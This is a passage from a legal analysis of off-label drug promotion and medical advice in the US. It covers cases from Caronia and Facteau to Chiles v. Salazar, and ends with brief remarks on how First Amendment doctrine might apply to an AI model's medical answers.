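The judge reviewed Amarin's proposed statements and disclosures, modified them, and declared only the resulting combination truthful and non-misleading on the information then available. His review matters because an accurate statement can still mislead. A doctor who hears that Vascepa lowers triglycerides may assume that it prevents heart attacks, much as doctors once assumed that encainide and flecainide saved lives.

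*Amarin* was an unusually good case for a manufacturer because the FDA had agreed to the trial's design and largely conceded that the proposed statements were true. It was also a district court decision, which does not bind other courts. The parties settled in March 2016, and the National Law Review predicted that the outcome would discourage the government from bringing misbranding and False Claims Act cases based only on truthful speech.

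### Speech as evidence of intended use

The government's main answer to *Caronia* is that misbranding law punishes the distribution of a drug and uses speech only to show what the drug is for. The government relies on *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not forbid using speech to prove motive, intent or another element of a crime. The Court let prosecutors use a defendant's statements to prove a racial motive for an assault.

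In *Whitaker v. Thompson* (2004), the D.C. Circuit applied this principle to the FDCA. The plaintiff wanted to sell saw palmetto, a plant extract, with a label claiming that it treated a disease. The extract was legal to sell without approval unless the seller intended it to be used as a "drug". The court held that the FDA could use the claim as evidence of that intent, and it reaffirmed the rule in *Nicopure Labs v. FDA* (2019), a case about e-cigarettes.

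*United States v. Facteau* applied the theory to executives of Acclarent, a medical device company. Judge Lipez's opinion in the case (2023) describes the company's Stratus device as a small balloon with tiny pores that a surgeon placed in the sinuses. The FDA had cleared it to hold open a surgical opening and release saline, but Acclarent had designed it to release Kenalog, a steroid, over about two weeks. The company had matched the pores to Kenalog's thickness, so saline ran out almost at once.

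In 2007 the FDA told Acclarent that it would need new clearance before marketing Stratus for use with other therapeutic agents. The company began two clinical studies to support using the device to deliver steroids but completed neither, one because the FDA found that it posed a significant risk and the other after reports of adverse events. Acclarent sold the device for steroid delivery anyway and trained representatives to ask surgeons leading questions to get them to ask about Kenalog, a steroid. It earned $33.5 million from Stratus between 2008 and 2011.

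William Facteau, the former chief executive, and Patrick Fabian, the former head of sales, went on trial in 2016. The jury acquitted them of conspiracy and wire fraud and found no intent to defraud or mislead. It convicted them of ten misdemeanors for distributing an adulterated and misbranded device, and the judge fined Facteau $1 million and Fabian $500,000. Tyler notes in *U.S. v. Facteau* that the verdict followed a string of government losses going back more than fifteen years.

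The trial judge had told jurors that they could consider truthful promotion as evidence of intended use but could not convict "based solely on" it. Facteau argued that they should not have considered it at all, but the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in 2023. It distinguished *Caronia* on two grounds. The prosecutors in *Facteau* had evidence besides the promotion, namely internal plans, the company's regulatory strategy and the device's design. The jury had also based its misbranding verdict on the lack of FDA clearance, while Caronia's prosecutors had argued that Xyrem's labeling lacked adequate directions for the uses he promoted.

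Facteau also argued that FDA guidance protecting some communications, such as answers to unsolicited questions, from use as evidence burdened other speech because of its content. The court replied that the guidance only reduces the amount of speech the government can use against a company. But because Facteau had not raised the argument at trial, the court considered only whether the trial judge had made an obvious error. A company that raises the argument at trial could still get a fuller review.

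### Does the evidence theory answer Caronia?

The government's best argument is that the law often makes an otherwise legal act illegal because of its purpose. Livingston gives the example of an employer who may refuse to promote someone for a bad attitude but not for being a woman. If the employer's remarks reveal the second reason, a court may use them as evidence. Similarly, Orphan could sell Xyrem for narcolepsy but not for a use outside its labeling. Caronia's talk would not have been a crime if no one had intended to sell the drug. By contrast, an advertisement or the release of data was enough by itself to violate the laws in *Western States* and *Sorrell*.

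Livingston also argues that drug law could not work unless courts could use a seller's claims as evidence. A hardware store may sell turpentine, even if a customer uses it as a pain reliever. The store becomes a drug seller only if it markets the turpentine for pain. If the First Amendment prevented courts from considering that claim, a company could sell almost any legal substance as medicine without approval, as long as no one could prove the claim false.

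On the other side, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in a brief in *Facteau* that the government cannot use speech as the "trigger" that makes lawful conduct unlawful. Assault is a crime whatever the attacker says, but selling an approved drug to a doctor is not. Two companies might sell identical trazodone, with identical labeling, to doctors they know prescribe it for sleep. Under the 2021 rule, that knowledge alone does not establish a new intended use. But if one company truthfully discusses the evidence on insomnia and the other stays silent, the government may be able to prosecute only the first. The company's speech would then determine whether it could be prosecuted, even if the government called that speech evidence.

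The lawyer Stephen McConnell criticizes *Facteau* on different grounds, arguing that the court allowed truthful promotion as "evidence of intent" although the executives were convicted of offenses that did not require intent. This objection is weaker, because "intent" has two meanings here. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the executives meant to break the law, but they did have to prove the intended use of the device.

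We can test the evidence theory by asking what would remain of a case without the truthful promotion. In *Facteau*, the pores, the internal plans and the abandoned studies would still suggest that Acclarent intended Stratus for steroids, so the speech was evidence of an intent that existed apart from it. In *Caronia*, Livingston herself accepted that without the statements by Caronia and other representatives, the jury probably would not have found an unapproved intended use. Applying the evidence theory there comes close to banning the speech itself.

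A problem with this test is that it would also protect the saw palmetto seller in *Whitaker*, whose sale was unlawful only because of the claim on the label. One possible answer is to limit the stronger protection to approved prescription drugs, because the FDA has already reviewed their general safety and a doctor decides whether to prescribe them. *Caronia* confined its holding to approved drugs, but Livingston considered the two cases indistinguishable, and the Supreme Court has not settled the matter.

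The type of charge may also matter less than the First Circuit suggested. McConnell (2023) agrees with the court that failing to obtain clearance is less closely tied to speech than inadequate directions for use. But when a company promotes an approved drug for a new use, prosecutors can often charge either inadequate directions or the sale of an unapproved drug, and both charges require proof of the intended use. If changing the charge were enough to avoid *Caronia*, that decision's protection would depend largely on how prosecutors drafted the case.

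### What the courts have settled

The government may punish false or misleading promotion, but it must justify restrictions on truthful commercial speech under at least the *Central Hudson* test. In some cases, it may also use promotional speech as evidence of intended use. Lipez cites decisions from several circuits on this point and notes that even the Second Circuit has said *Caronia* left the theory open.

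Courts have not agreed on whether a misbranding case can succeed when truthful promotion is the only substantial evidence. *Caronia* rejects a prosecution that treats the promotion itself as the crime, and *Amarin* reads *Caronia* as barring any misbranding case based on truthful speech alone. *Facteau* upheld convictions that also rested on other evidence. The jury instructions it approved did not allow a conviction based only on truthful statements, so the First Circuit did not have to decide whether the Constitution requires that limit. The appeals courts therefore differ in their results and in how readily they accept the government's theory, but they have not given opposite answers to the same question.

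The Supreme Court declined to hear *Facteau* on October 7, 2024, according to Law360's *High Court Denies Petition Filed By Executives Convicted Of Off-Label Marketing* (2024). The denial left the convictions in place but did not endorse the First Circuit's reasoning. These cases also do not address what a clinician may tell a patient, a separate First Amendment question that the Court took up in *Chiles v. Salazar*.

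### Vanda v. FDA and the disputed disclaimer

Vanda Pharmaceuticals tried to extend the protection. Its drug Hetlioz is approved for two rare conditions, Non-24-Hour Sleep-Wake Disorder and Smith-Magenis syndrome, but not for jet lag. Vanda points to three studies to support using it for jet lag. In a very small trial involving travel to the United Kingdom, 13 people who received Hetlioz slept nearly three hours longer than 12 people in a control group, according to Fierce Pharma's *Vanda's shares drop after 2nd FDA rejection for Hetlioz*.

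After the FDA refused to approve the use, Vanda sued over its right to tell doctors about it. It filed in federal court in Texas on April 9, 2025, according to BioSpace's *Vanda Sues FDA Again, This Time Over Off-Label Use of Hetlioz*. A Texas physician and a traveler with frequent jet lag joined as plaintiffs, according to Law360's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals Inc. et al v. Food and Drug Administration et al* (2025). Their participation drew attention to the interests of people who want the information.

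Vanda objected in particular to the disclaimer in the FDA's 2025 guidance, which says that the safety and effectiveness of the unapproved use have not been established. Steptoe's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. FDA* explains that Vanda believes its evidence establishes both. Vanda argued that the FDA was forcing it to state an opinion it did not hold, because it would lose the guidance's protection from prosecution if it omitted the disclaimer.

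The FDA can reasonably reply that the guidance is voluntary and, on the First Circuit's reasoning, adds protection rather than taking any away. But a company that fears criminal charges may feel it has little choice. The disclaimer also makes two claims. No one can dispute that the FDA has not approved Hetlioz for jet lag, but scientists may disagree about whether the drug's effectiveness has been "established". A disclaimer limited to the first claim would be easier to defend. It would also preserve disclaimers as an alternative to a ban, an option the FDA could lose if courts both protected truthful promotion and struck down mandatory disclaimers.

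In a separate case about the approval process, the D.C. Circuit held on August 15, 2025, that the FDA had improperly denied Vanda a hearing on its jet lag application, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Demise of FDA's Administrative Summary Judgment Standard* (2025). The court said the agency could not refuse a hearing where there was a genuine dispute about a material fact. The ruling supports Vanda's view that the evidence is open to debate, but it does not show that the drug works for jet lag. The FDA has since rejected the application a second time. In March 2026 it granted a public evidentiary hearing, the first of its kind in more than 40 years, according to BriefGlance's *FDA Grants Rare Hearing for Vanda's Jet Lag Drug After Court Reversal*.

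The speech case appears to have ended without a decision on the First Amendment. In a 2025 settlement, Vanda agreed to dismiss two lawsuits outright. Fierce Pharma's *Vanda and the FDA make nice, agreeing to squash several disputes* describes one as concerning "a label request for Hetlioz in jet lag disorder". That may be the Texas case, but the description fits a dispute over approval at least as well. There is no known ruling on Vanda's speech claims, so it remains uncertain whether the FDA can require a disclaimer that the company believes is false as a condition of protection from prosecution.

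## What lets a clinician recommend an unapproved use, and what holds the clinician to account?

A doctor does not need the FDA's permission to recommend trazodone for sleep, an unapproved use. Under the practice of medicine doctrine, the FDA regulates products, while states and the medical profession regulate how doctors use them. The FDCA does not state this doctrine for drugs. Courts and the FDA have inferred it from the statute's history, the agency's own statements and a provision about medical devices. The doctrine limits only the FDA, so doctors still answer to state licensing boards and to patients who sue.

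### Where the doctrine comes from

While Congress was drafting the FDCA in the 1930s, doctors worried that the law would interfere with their work. Senator Royal Copeland, one of its main supporters, assured them that it would not. According to *§2.3 Act of 1938*, a history of the statute, a Senate bill of February 1934 broadened the definition of "drug" but added that it was "not to regulate the practice of medicine". The definition that Congress enacted omits that phrase, so for drugs the doctrine rests more on legislators' statements than on the text of the statute.

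The FDA has long accepted that doctors prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses. In a 1972 notice that Klasmeier quotes, the agency wrote that Congress clearly "did not intend" the FDA to interfere with medical practice. The FDA's rules for investigational drugs also exempt a doctor who uses an approved drug for an unapproved purpose in ordinary practice, so a doctor can prescribe trazodone for sleep without setting up a study.

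The government tested the limits of this freedom in *United States v. Evers* (1978). It asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama to stop a doctor named Evers from giving chelation therapy, in which a drug binds metals in the blood. Doctors use such drugs for metal poisoning, but Evers gave them to patients with hardened arteries. The court noted that the case was not about malpractice, false advertising or Evers's license. It refused the government's request, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 1981, partly because Evers had treated his own patients and had not distributed the drug to other doctors.

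Congress wrote part of the doctrine into the FDCA in 1997. Section 396, *Practice of medicine* (United States Code, 2024), provides that nothing in the act shall "limit or interfere with" a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate practitioner-patient relationship. The section also leaves in place existing bans on manufacturers promoting unapproved uses.

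Klasmeier cites section 396 for the claim that the FDCA "expressly protects" unapproved use, but the section covers only devices. Congress may have left drugs out on purpose, or it may have thought the principle was already settled for them. The second explanation fits the history better, since the FDA had stated the principle for drugs 25 years earlier. A court that reads the text strictly could still refuse to apply the section to drugs.

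The U.S. Supreme Court endorsed the doctrine in *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), which also concerned devices. AcroMed wanted to sell bone screws for spinal surgery. The FDA refused twice, the second time noting risks that other spinal devices did not pose. AcroMed and its consultant, Buckman, then split the device into its parts and applied to sell them for the long bones of the arms and legs. The FDA agreed in 1986, and surgeons used the screws in spines. Plaintiffs eventually filed some 2,300 lawsuits about the devices, many accusing the two companies of deceiving the FDA about the intended use.

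The Court held that federal law barred these fraud claims, because policing fraud on the FDA is the federal government's job. It reasoned that state lawsuits might discourage companies from seeking clearance for devices with valuable unapproved uses. The Court called such uses an "accepted and necessary corollary" of the FDA's task of regulating devices without directly interfering with medical practice.

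No one in *Buckman* had tried to restrict a doctor, so the Court did not have to decide how far a doctor's freedom goes. The case also shows a drawback of that freedom. The FDA had twice refused to clear the screws for use in spines, but once it cleared them for arms and legs, surgeons could lawfully put them in spines.

The doctrine does not cover products that no one may lawfully sell. CRSToday's *Understanding On-Label, Off-Label, and Unapproved Products* describes a case in which Texas sued a women's health practice for implanting contraceptive devices that were imported from Canada and lacked FDA approval. The state sought up to $20,000 per violation.

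### Apter and the agency that gave advice

In *Apter*, three doctors accused the FDA of practicing medicine itself. The FDA has approved ivermectin tablets for some parasitic worms in people, and other versions of the drug for livestock. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some people took the livestock versions and needed medical care. The FDA responded with web pages and social media posts, including one that began "You are not a horse" and ended "Stop it." The doctors, who had prescribed the human version to thousands of COVID patients, argued that the posts interfered with their practice.

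A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. In *Apter v. Department of Health & Human Services*, the doctors argued that Congress had authorized the FDA to share information about drugs but not to recommend for or against a treatment. The FDA replied that its posts were purely informational and that some linked to a page telling readers to consult their health care provider. Judge Willett (2023) rejected this defense because all six publications contained commands, and the linked page was titled "Why You Should Not Use Ivermectin to Treat or Prevent COVID-19". He wrote that the FDA may "inform, announce, and apprise" but may not "endorse, denounce, or advise".

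The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, decided only whether the lawsuit could continue. It found the doctors' argument plausible, did not consider whether ivermectin works against COVID, and left open whether section 396 protects prescriptions for drugs. The lower court had said it does not. The parties then settled. In the *Stipulation of Dismissal* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2024), the FDA agreed to remove the page and the posts but kept the right to publish a revised page. Neither side admitted wrongdoing. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organization, has corrected claims that a court ruled the FDA had broken the law.

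Alexander (2023), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug companies, considered the flaws in the court's reasoning "not so egregious" but found "something fundamentally off about the result". Information is hard to separate from advice. Under the court's reasoning, the FDA could still write that current data do not show ivermectin to be effective against COVID, but most readers would take that as advice not to use it. The lawyers Berman and Heisey (2024), in *Apter v. Department of Health and Human Services*, add that the ruling casts doubt on the FDA's warnings about health fraud, many of which also tell people what to avoid.

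*Apter* does not establish that only physicians may give medical advice. The FDA had trouble in that case because it could not point to a statute authorizing its recommendations. A newspaper or an AI company does not need permission from Congress to speak, although other laws may restrict what it says.

The lawsuit also illustrates how institutions other than the FDA discipline doctors. The FDA had not ordered any of the actions against the three plaintiffs. Apter alleged that he was referred to two state medical boards, with the FDA's posts attached to the referrals. He and another plaintiff, Mary Bowden, said that pharmacies had refused to fill their ivermectin prescriptions. Bowden also lost her admitting privileges at a hospital, and the third doctor, Paul Marik, lost positions at a hospital and a medical school.

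### The license and the examination

A state license allows a doctor to practice, and the state's medical board can restrict, suspend or revoke it for incompetence or misconduct. Prescribing for an unapproved use is not misconduct in itself. Boards are more likely to object if a doctor prescribes without properly evaluating the patient or keeps using a treatment that the profession considers dangerous. But boards depend heavily on complaints, so they may never hear about a poor prescription that caused no obvious injury. The First Amendment may also limit a board's power to punish what a doctor says. A general AI model has no license that a board could suspend or revoke.

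The examination matters because a drug that suits most people with a condition may be wrong for a particular patient, and even an accurate journal article about the drug can't show whether it is. Before prescribing trazodone for sleep, a careful doctor would ask what else the patient takes, whether the patient has heart disease, and whether depression or sleep apnea is causing the insomnia. The doctor may then decide the patient needs a different treatment.

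### A malpractice claim for an unapproved prescription

Suppose a doctor prescribes trazodone for insomnia to an older man who takes medicine for high blood pressure. Trazodone can make blood pressure drop when a person stands up. One night the man gets out of bed, faints and breaks his hip. To win a malpractice claim, he must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty is usually the easiest to prove. By accepting the man as a patient, the doctor took on a duty to treat him with reasonable care. A doctor whose lecture the man attended would normally owe him no such duty.

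The main dispute would be about breach. The man must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning the care a reasonably competent clinician would have given in the circumstances. Both sides would normally call medical experts. His expert could cite the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's advice, and the doctor's expert could cite the favorable reviews and how widely doctors prescribe the drug for sleep. Many states accept a treatment that a respectable minority of doctors would use, so the man might do better to argue that his doctor ignored the blood pressure medicine or chose too high a dose.

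The drug's unapproved status does not by itself prove a breach, but jurors may hear about it, and courts have disagreed about how much weight the labeling deserves. In *Mulder v. Parke Davis* (1970), the Minnesota Supreme Court treated a departure from the manufacturer's clear instructions as initial evidence of negligence and required the doctor to explain the departure. In *Ramon v. Farr* (1989), the Utah Supreme Court treated labeling as only one piece of evidence among others. Utah's approach makes more sense when the labeling omits a use, since the manufacturer may have had no commercial reason to add it. Ignoring a specific warning is much stronger evidence of carelessness than prescribing for an omitted use.

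The man must also prove causation. If he had often fainted at night before he took trazodone, the doctor could argue that he would have fallen anyway. Damage is clear because he broke a hip and needed treatment, but it would be much harder to show if the drug had merely failed to help him sleep.

Malpractice law therefore deals better with visible injuries than with ineffective treatment. The standard of care also depends on professional opinion, so it protects patients from doctors who fall behind their profession but not from a mistake that the whole profession is making. Before the heart-drug trial, for example, a doctor who prescribed encainide or flecainide after a heart attack could have found many colleagues to testify that this was reasonable.

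The standard of care can also require an unapproved use. *Physician-Directed Applications*, a paper from the American Association of Neurological Surgeons (AANS), notes that it is not uncommon for such uses to become the standard of care, and that some appear in standard textbooks. A specialist who refused to consider any use outside the labeling could therefore be negligent.

### Must the doctor say that a use is unapproved?

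A doctor who chooses a reasonable treatment can still be liable for not explaining it. In an informed consent claim, the patient argues that the doctor failed to disclose an important risk or alternative, that the undisclosed risk caused an injury, and that the patient would have refused the treatment if told. Some states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would have disclosed, while others require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would have wanted to know, an approach associated with *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972).

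The man with the broken hip could argue that his doctor should have warned him about fainting. It is less clear that the doctor also had to tell him that the FDA had not approved trazodone for sleep. Two state courts considered this question in cases about bone screws in the spine. In *Klein v. Biscup* (1996), an Ohio appeals court held that unapproved status is not itself a medical risk that a surgeon must disclose. In *Southard v. Temple University Hospital* (2001), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court also declined to require surgeons to disclose the FDA's classification of the screws.

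These courts were right that regulatory status is not a side effect. A patient who hears that a use is "unapproved" may also wrongly conclude that the FDA has rejected it. But it can still be useful for a patient to know that the FDA has not reviewed the evidence for this use and found it sufficient. That matters little if good trials and guidelines support the use, and much more if the doctor is relying on a few case reports. The Quebec study by Eguale and colleagues also supports distinguishing uses with strong evidence from those with weak evidence.

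### What professional bodies expect

The UK's General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses and disciplines doctors, makes disclosure depend on how well established the use is. Its *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices* uses "unlicensed" both for medicines with no UK license and for licensed medicines used outside their terms. If authoritative clinical guidance supports the use, a general explanation of why the license doesn't cover it may be enough. In an emergency, or when there is no realistic alternative and the information would probably cause distress, the doctor may not need to raise the subject. If the use is not routine, or a suitable licensed medicine is available, the doctor should tell the patient and explain the choice. Doctors must always answer patients' questions about medicines fully and honestly.

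In similar advice, *Off-label or unlicensed use of medicines*, the UK government asks doctors to explain their reasons when little evidence supports a use or when the use is innovative. It also gives health professionals a responsibility to help monitor medicines by reporting suspected adverse reactions.

Under the GMC's rules, doctors should usually keep to a medicine's license, but they may depart from it if they have assessed the patient and concluded, for medical reasons, that the patient's specific needs require it. A child may need a medicine whose license covers only adults, for example, or a patient may need a dose that the license doesn't mention. The doctor must be satisfied that there is enough evidence or experience to show the medicine is safe and effective. The doctor must also take responsibility for monitoring and follow-up, or make sure that another suitable professional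 will. Patients' records should usually include the clinical findings, the treatments proposed and the information shared with the patient. If the prescription departs from common practice, the doctor must also record the reasons.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' association, gives individual judgment more room than the GMC's guidance does. *Upholding Physician Autonomy in Evidence-Based Off-Label Prescribing and Condemning Pharmaceutical Price Manipulation* (2024), a resolution proposed to the AMA's policymaking body, reproduces the association's existing policy. The policy supports unapproved uses based on "sound scientific evidence or sound medical opinion", so sound opinion can be enough without scientific evidence. Unlike the GMC's guidance, it does not ask doctors to prefer approved treatments.

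The AMA's policy claims less freedom for manufacturers than for doctors. It supports continued FDA regulation of manufacturers' promotion and says that the articles they send doctors should be independently derived, peer reviewed and complete. It also makes doctors responsible for interpreting information from any source before they act on it. The association is not neutral about doctors' freedom, since it wants insurers to pay for appropriate unapproved uses, but it treats limits on manufacturers as compatible with that freedom.

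Sometimes the patient raises the unapproved use first. MDDUS, a UK organization that advises doctors on legal and professional problems, tells doctors to ask why the patient wants the drug, what they understand about it and what result they expect. A doctor who thinks the drug would not serve the patient's needs should not prescribe it, but should give reasons, discuss other options and mention the patient's right to a second opinion.

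### When a manufacturer pays the doctor

A doctor paid by a manufacturer to speak about its drug has a commercial reason for doing so. Peter Gleason, the doctor in the *Caronia* case, could lawfully have recommended Xyrem for fibromyalgia to one of his own patients. But when Orphan Medical, the drug's manufacturer, paid him to talk to other doctors about it, the government could treat his words as the company's and use them as evidence of a new intended use.

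The audience matters as well as the money. Gleason would have examined his own patients, explained the risks to them and answered for the result, but at a company event he would have been addressing doctors whose patients he had never met. If one of those patients later had a seizure, the patient would ordinarily sue the prescribing doctor, because Gleason would have owed the patient no duty of care. The speaker is therefore trusted as a doctor but avoids much of the accountability that justifies that trust.

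Other laws partly fill this gap. The federal Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to pay a doctor to induce prescriptions that federal health programs will cover. Manufacturers must also report many of their payments to doctors, which the government publishes in the Open Payments database. Disclosure helps listeners only if they look up the speaker or hear about the payment at the event, and it doesn't correct a misleading talk.

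Independent doctors can have commercial motives too. A doctor who owns a ketamine clinic earns money by recommending ketamine for depression, an unapproved use. The practice of medicine doctrine still protects the doctor's prescriptions, but rules on deceptive advertising apply to the clinic's claims. The law gives clinicians more freedom than manufacturers largely because clinicians must assess each patient and can lose a license or a lawsuit if they do it badly, not because it assumes they are disinterested.

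### The two roles compared

The table describes US practice and follows the FDA's position on manufacturers. Courts still disagree about how far the FDA may restrict a manufacturer's truthful promotion. The clinician's column covers only clinicians whom no manufacturer is paying to speak.

| | Manufacturer | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| **To a patient** | May not promote an unapproved use. May answer the patient's unprompted question with a truthful, balanced private reply. | May recommend and prescribe an unapproved use after assessing the patient. Must explain important risks and alternatives. |
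| **To other clinicians** | May send scientifically sound publications with the disclosures the FDA recommends, and may answer unprompted questions. | May discuss the evidence and recommend the use as an independent colleague. |
| **To the public** | May advertise approved uses. If someone asks publicly about an unapproved use, may say that it is unapproved and direct the person to the company's medical department. | May give a general opinion about an unapproved use. May not advertise services deceptively. |
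| **Evidence needed** | Substantial evidence to add a use to the labeling. Scientifically sound studies for publications about unapproved uses. | Enough to meet the standard of care. AMA policy accepts sound scientific evidence or sound medical opinion. |
| **Duties afterward** | Must report adverse events to the FDA and keep the labeling up to date. | Must monitor the patient, arrange follow-up and keep records. |
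| **Who can take action** | The FDA and the Justice Department, whistleblowers under the False Claims Act, and injured patients through product liability suits. | State medical boards, hospitals, and injured patients through malpractice and informed consent claims. |

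## Does the First Amendment protect medical advice, including advice from a model?

The First Amendment protects much of what a doctor tells a patient, but how strongly depends on the kind of rule the government imposes. Courts are most suspicious of a rule that forbids one opinion about a treatment. They more readily accept a license requirement for individual advice or a lawsuit by an injured patient. With a general AI model, courts must first decide whether its answers are speech and, if so, whose, which they have not yet settled.

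### Recommending a drug without prescribing it

In 1996 California voters legalized medical marijuana, but federal law still prohibited the drug, so doctors could not prescribe it. Federal officials threatened that doctors who recommended it would lose their licenses to prescribe controlled substances, and a group of doctors and patients sued. In *Conant v. Walters* (2002), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld an order protecting the doctors. The order barred the government from revoking a doctor's license, or opening an investigation that might lead to revocation, solely because the doctor had recommended marijuana.

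The government argued that a recommendation helps a patient obtain an illegal drug. The court answered that doctors do not become accomplices just because they can foresee what a patient may do with honest advice. The government could still prosecute a doctor who deliberately helped a patient get marijuana. The court also objected that the policy punished doctors for only one opinion, that marijuana would help a particular patient.

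A doctor who recommends trazodone for sleep has a stronger case than the doctors in *Conant*, because the patient can lawfully take the drug. But *Conant* binds only courts within the Ninth Circuit, and it concerned federal officials, not the state boards that regulate medicine.

The Supreme Court considered professional advice more generally in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California required licensed crisis pregnancy centers, most run by Christian groups that oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost contraception, prenatal care and abortion. Several appeals courts had already given less protection to "professional speech", meaning personalized advice that a licensed person bases on expert knowledge. The Supreme Court declined to recognize that category and ruled against the notice.

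The Court did accept two narrower kinds of rule. A state may require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in their commercial speech, and it may regulate professional conduct in a way that incidentally affects speech. Informed consent is the usual example of the second kind, since a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. California's notice was different because the centers had to post it whether or not anyone wanted a procedure. The Court did not decide in *NIFLA* whether regulating treatment that consists only of talk counts as regulating conduct.

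### Chiles v. Salazar

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking with them. A 2019 state law barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. It allowed them to offer acceptance and support, and to assist someone undergoing gender transition. Counselors who broke the law risked a fine, probation or losing their license.

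Chiles objected only to the law's effect on her conversations with clients who wanted this kind of help. She did not dispute that Colorado could ban physical techniques. Two lower courts treated the therapy as professional conduct and ruled against her. They asked only whether the law was rationally related to a legitimate government interest, a test that governments nearly always pass.

Eight of the nine Supreme Court justices rejected that approach in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that calling Chiles's speech a "treatment" did not turn it into conduct. A law that regulates conduct in most cases can still regulate speech in a particular one. He cited *Cohen v. California* (1971), in which the state charged a man with disturbing the peace for wearing a jacket with an obscene anti-draft slogan. He also cited a 2010 case about a ban on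 supporting terrorist groups, which the government had applied to lawyers and doctors who wanted to give such groups expert advice. In both cases the government said it was regulating conduct, but the people involved had only communicated or wanted to communicate.

The law also favored one viewpoint, because it allowed Chiles to help a gay client accept his orientation but not to help him try to change it. Colorado pointed out that she could still criticize the law, share information or send a client to someone without a license. The Court considered that insufficient because she still could not express the disfavored view when counseling clients who wanted to hear it.

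Colorado argued that its law affected speech only incidentally, since it covered many physical treatments too. The Court replied that the proportion of speech to conduct doesn't matter. A law regulates speech incidentally if it meets one of two tests:

1. It restricts the speech only because the speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct. An offer to sell contraband is an example.
2. It restricts expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to the message. A ban on outdoor fires, for instance, also stops people from burning flags in protest.

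Colorado's law met neither condition. Clients could lawfully try to change their behavior, so Chiles's advice was not part of a crime. The state also restricted the advice because of its content.

Colorado also compared its law with older rules on licensing, informed consent and malpractice. But the Court said that licensing laws have traditionally set qualifications and have not dictated opinions. Informed consent rules apply to physical procedures and usually require doctors to state facts. In a malpractice case, a patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, while Colorado could punish a counselor who had harmed no one. Malpractice law also sometimes lets patients consent to treatment outside the standard of care, and Colorado's law did not.

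The majority particularly worried that states would enforce a medical consensus that later proved wrong. In 1952 the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. Gorsuch wrote that, under Colorado's theory, a state could then have forbidden counselors to affirm their gay clients. A similar law in the 1980s could have silenced doctors who doubted that encainide and flecainide saved lives after a heart attack.

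The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to review Colorado's law under a stricter test, which few laws survive. It did not strike down the law.

### Kagan's reservation and Jackson's dissent

Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but wrote separately about content-based rules that don't favor a viewpoint. Strict scrutiny ordinarily applies to these rules too, but Kagan noted that the Court has often relaxed the test where it saw no real risk that the government was suppressing ideas, as in a recent trademark case. She thought the same "may well be true" of viewpoint-neutral rules about speech in doctors' and counselors' offices.

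Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, thought that category barely existed. She argued that a standard of care always favors one viewpoint. For example, a state may forbid a dietician to tell an anorexic patient to eat less without also forbidding the opposite advice. Kagan replied that some of the laws Jackson listed as threatened were viewpoint-neutral. That seems right for some of them, such as a Kansas rule against guaranteeing a cure. Jackson's argument is stronger for rules about which treatment to recommend.

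Jackson, unlike the majority, read *NIFLA* to mean that a restriction on speech is incidental if the state's main aim is to regulate treatment, even if the treatment consists of words. She considered it "happenstance, not logic" to give a therapist more freedom than a surgeon because one uses words and the other a scalpel. She also disputed the majority's history, citing nineteenth-century courts that held doctors liable for bad advice.

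Her theory would not cover everything a doctor says. She defined "professional medical speech" as speech within a professional-patient relationship, on a matter within the professional's expertise, to provide care. A doctor who praises a treatment in a lecture falls outside that definition. A general-purpose model probably does too, since it has no license and no professional relationship with the user. Jackson's reasons for giving the state more power over doctors therefore don't automatically apply to a model.

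### What the decision means for advice about drugs

The majority repeatedly mentioned that Chiles prescribed no medicine. A doctor who recommends trazodone usually also prescribes it, and prescribing is conduct. A state that wanted to stop doctors from using trazodone for insomnia could forbid them to prescribe it for that purpose. Such a law would not violate the First Amendment, because it would regulate what doctors do. The state could also require doctors to explain the risk of fainting before prescribing the drug, as an ordinary part of informed consent.

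A law that let doctors prescribe trazodone for sleep but barred them from saying it might help would be much harder to defend. The state could not rely on the first of the Court's two tests, because the prescription would be lawful. If the law also let doctors say trazodone does not help, it would discriminate by viewpoint, as Colorado's law did.

A rule requiring doctors to tell patients whenever the FDA has not approved a use falls between these cases. Regulatory status is a fact, and a rule that applied to every drug would not favor any opinion about a particular drug. Kagan's reasoning would help the state defend such a rule, as would the informed-consent precedents if it applied only when a doctor proposed treatment. Requiring the doctor to add that the drug's effectiveness "has not been established" would be riskier, for the reason Vanda gave when it objected to the FDA's disclaimer.

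A model that only answers questions can't write a prescription. In this respect it is more like Chiles than like a prescribing doctor, and a state would struggle to identify any conduct that its answers were incidental to. If courts treat a model's output as speech, the majority's reasoning could give the model's developer a stronger objection to some rules than a doctor would have, even though the doctor has more training and has examined the patient. That supports Jackson's complaint that the line between words and actions is a poor guide to medical risk.

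The First Amendment does not appear to bar malpractice suits over medical advice. *Chiles v. Salazar*, an analysis on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, concludes that the court's decision in that case leaves room for such suits and for licensing boards to discipline practitioners case by case when their advice harms patients. The man who broke his hip after taking trazodone could therefore still sue his doctor for careless advice. The analysis also notes that malpractice insurers might refuse to cover a disfavored therapy or charge more for it, which could have much the same effect as a ban.

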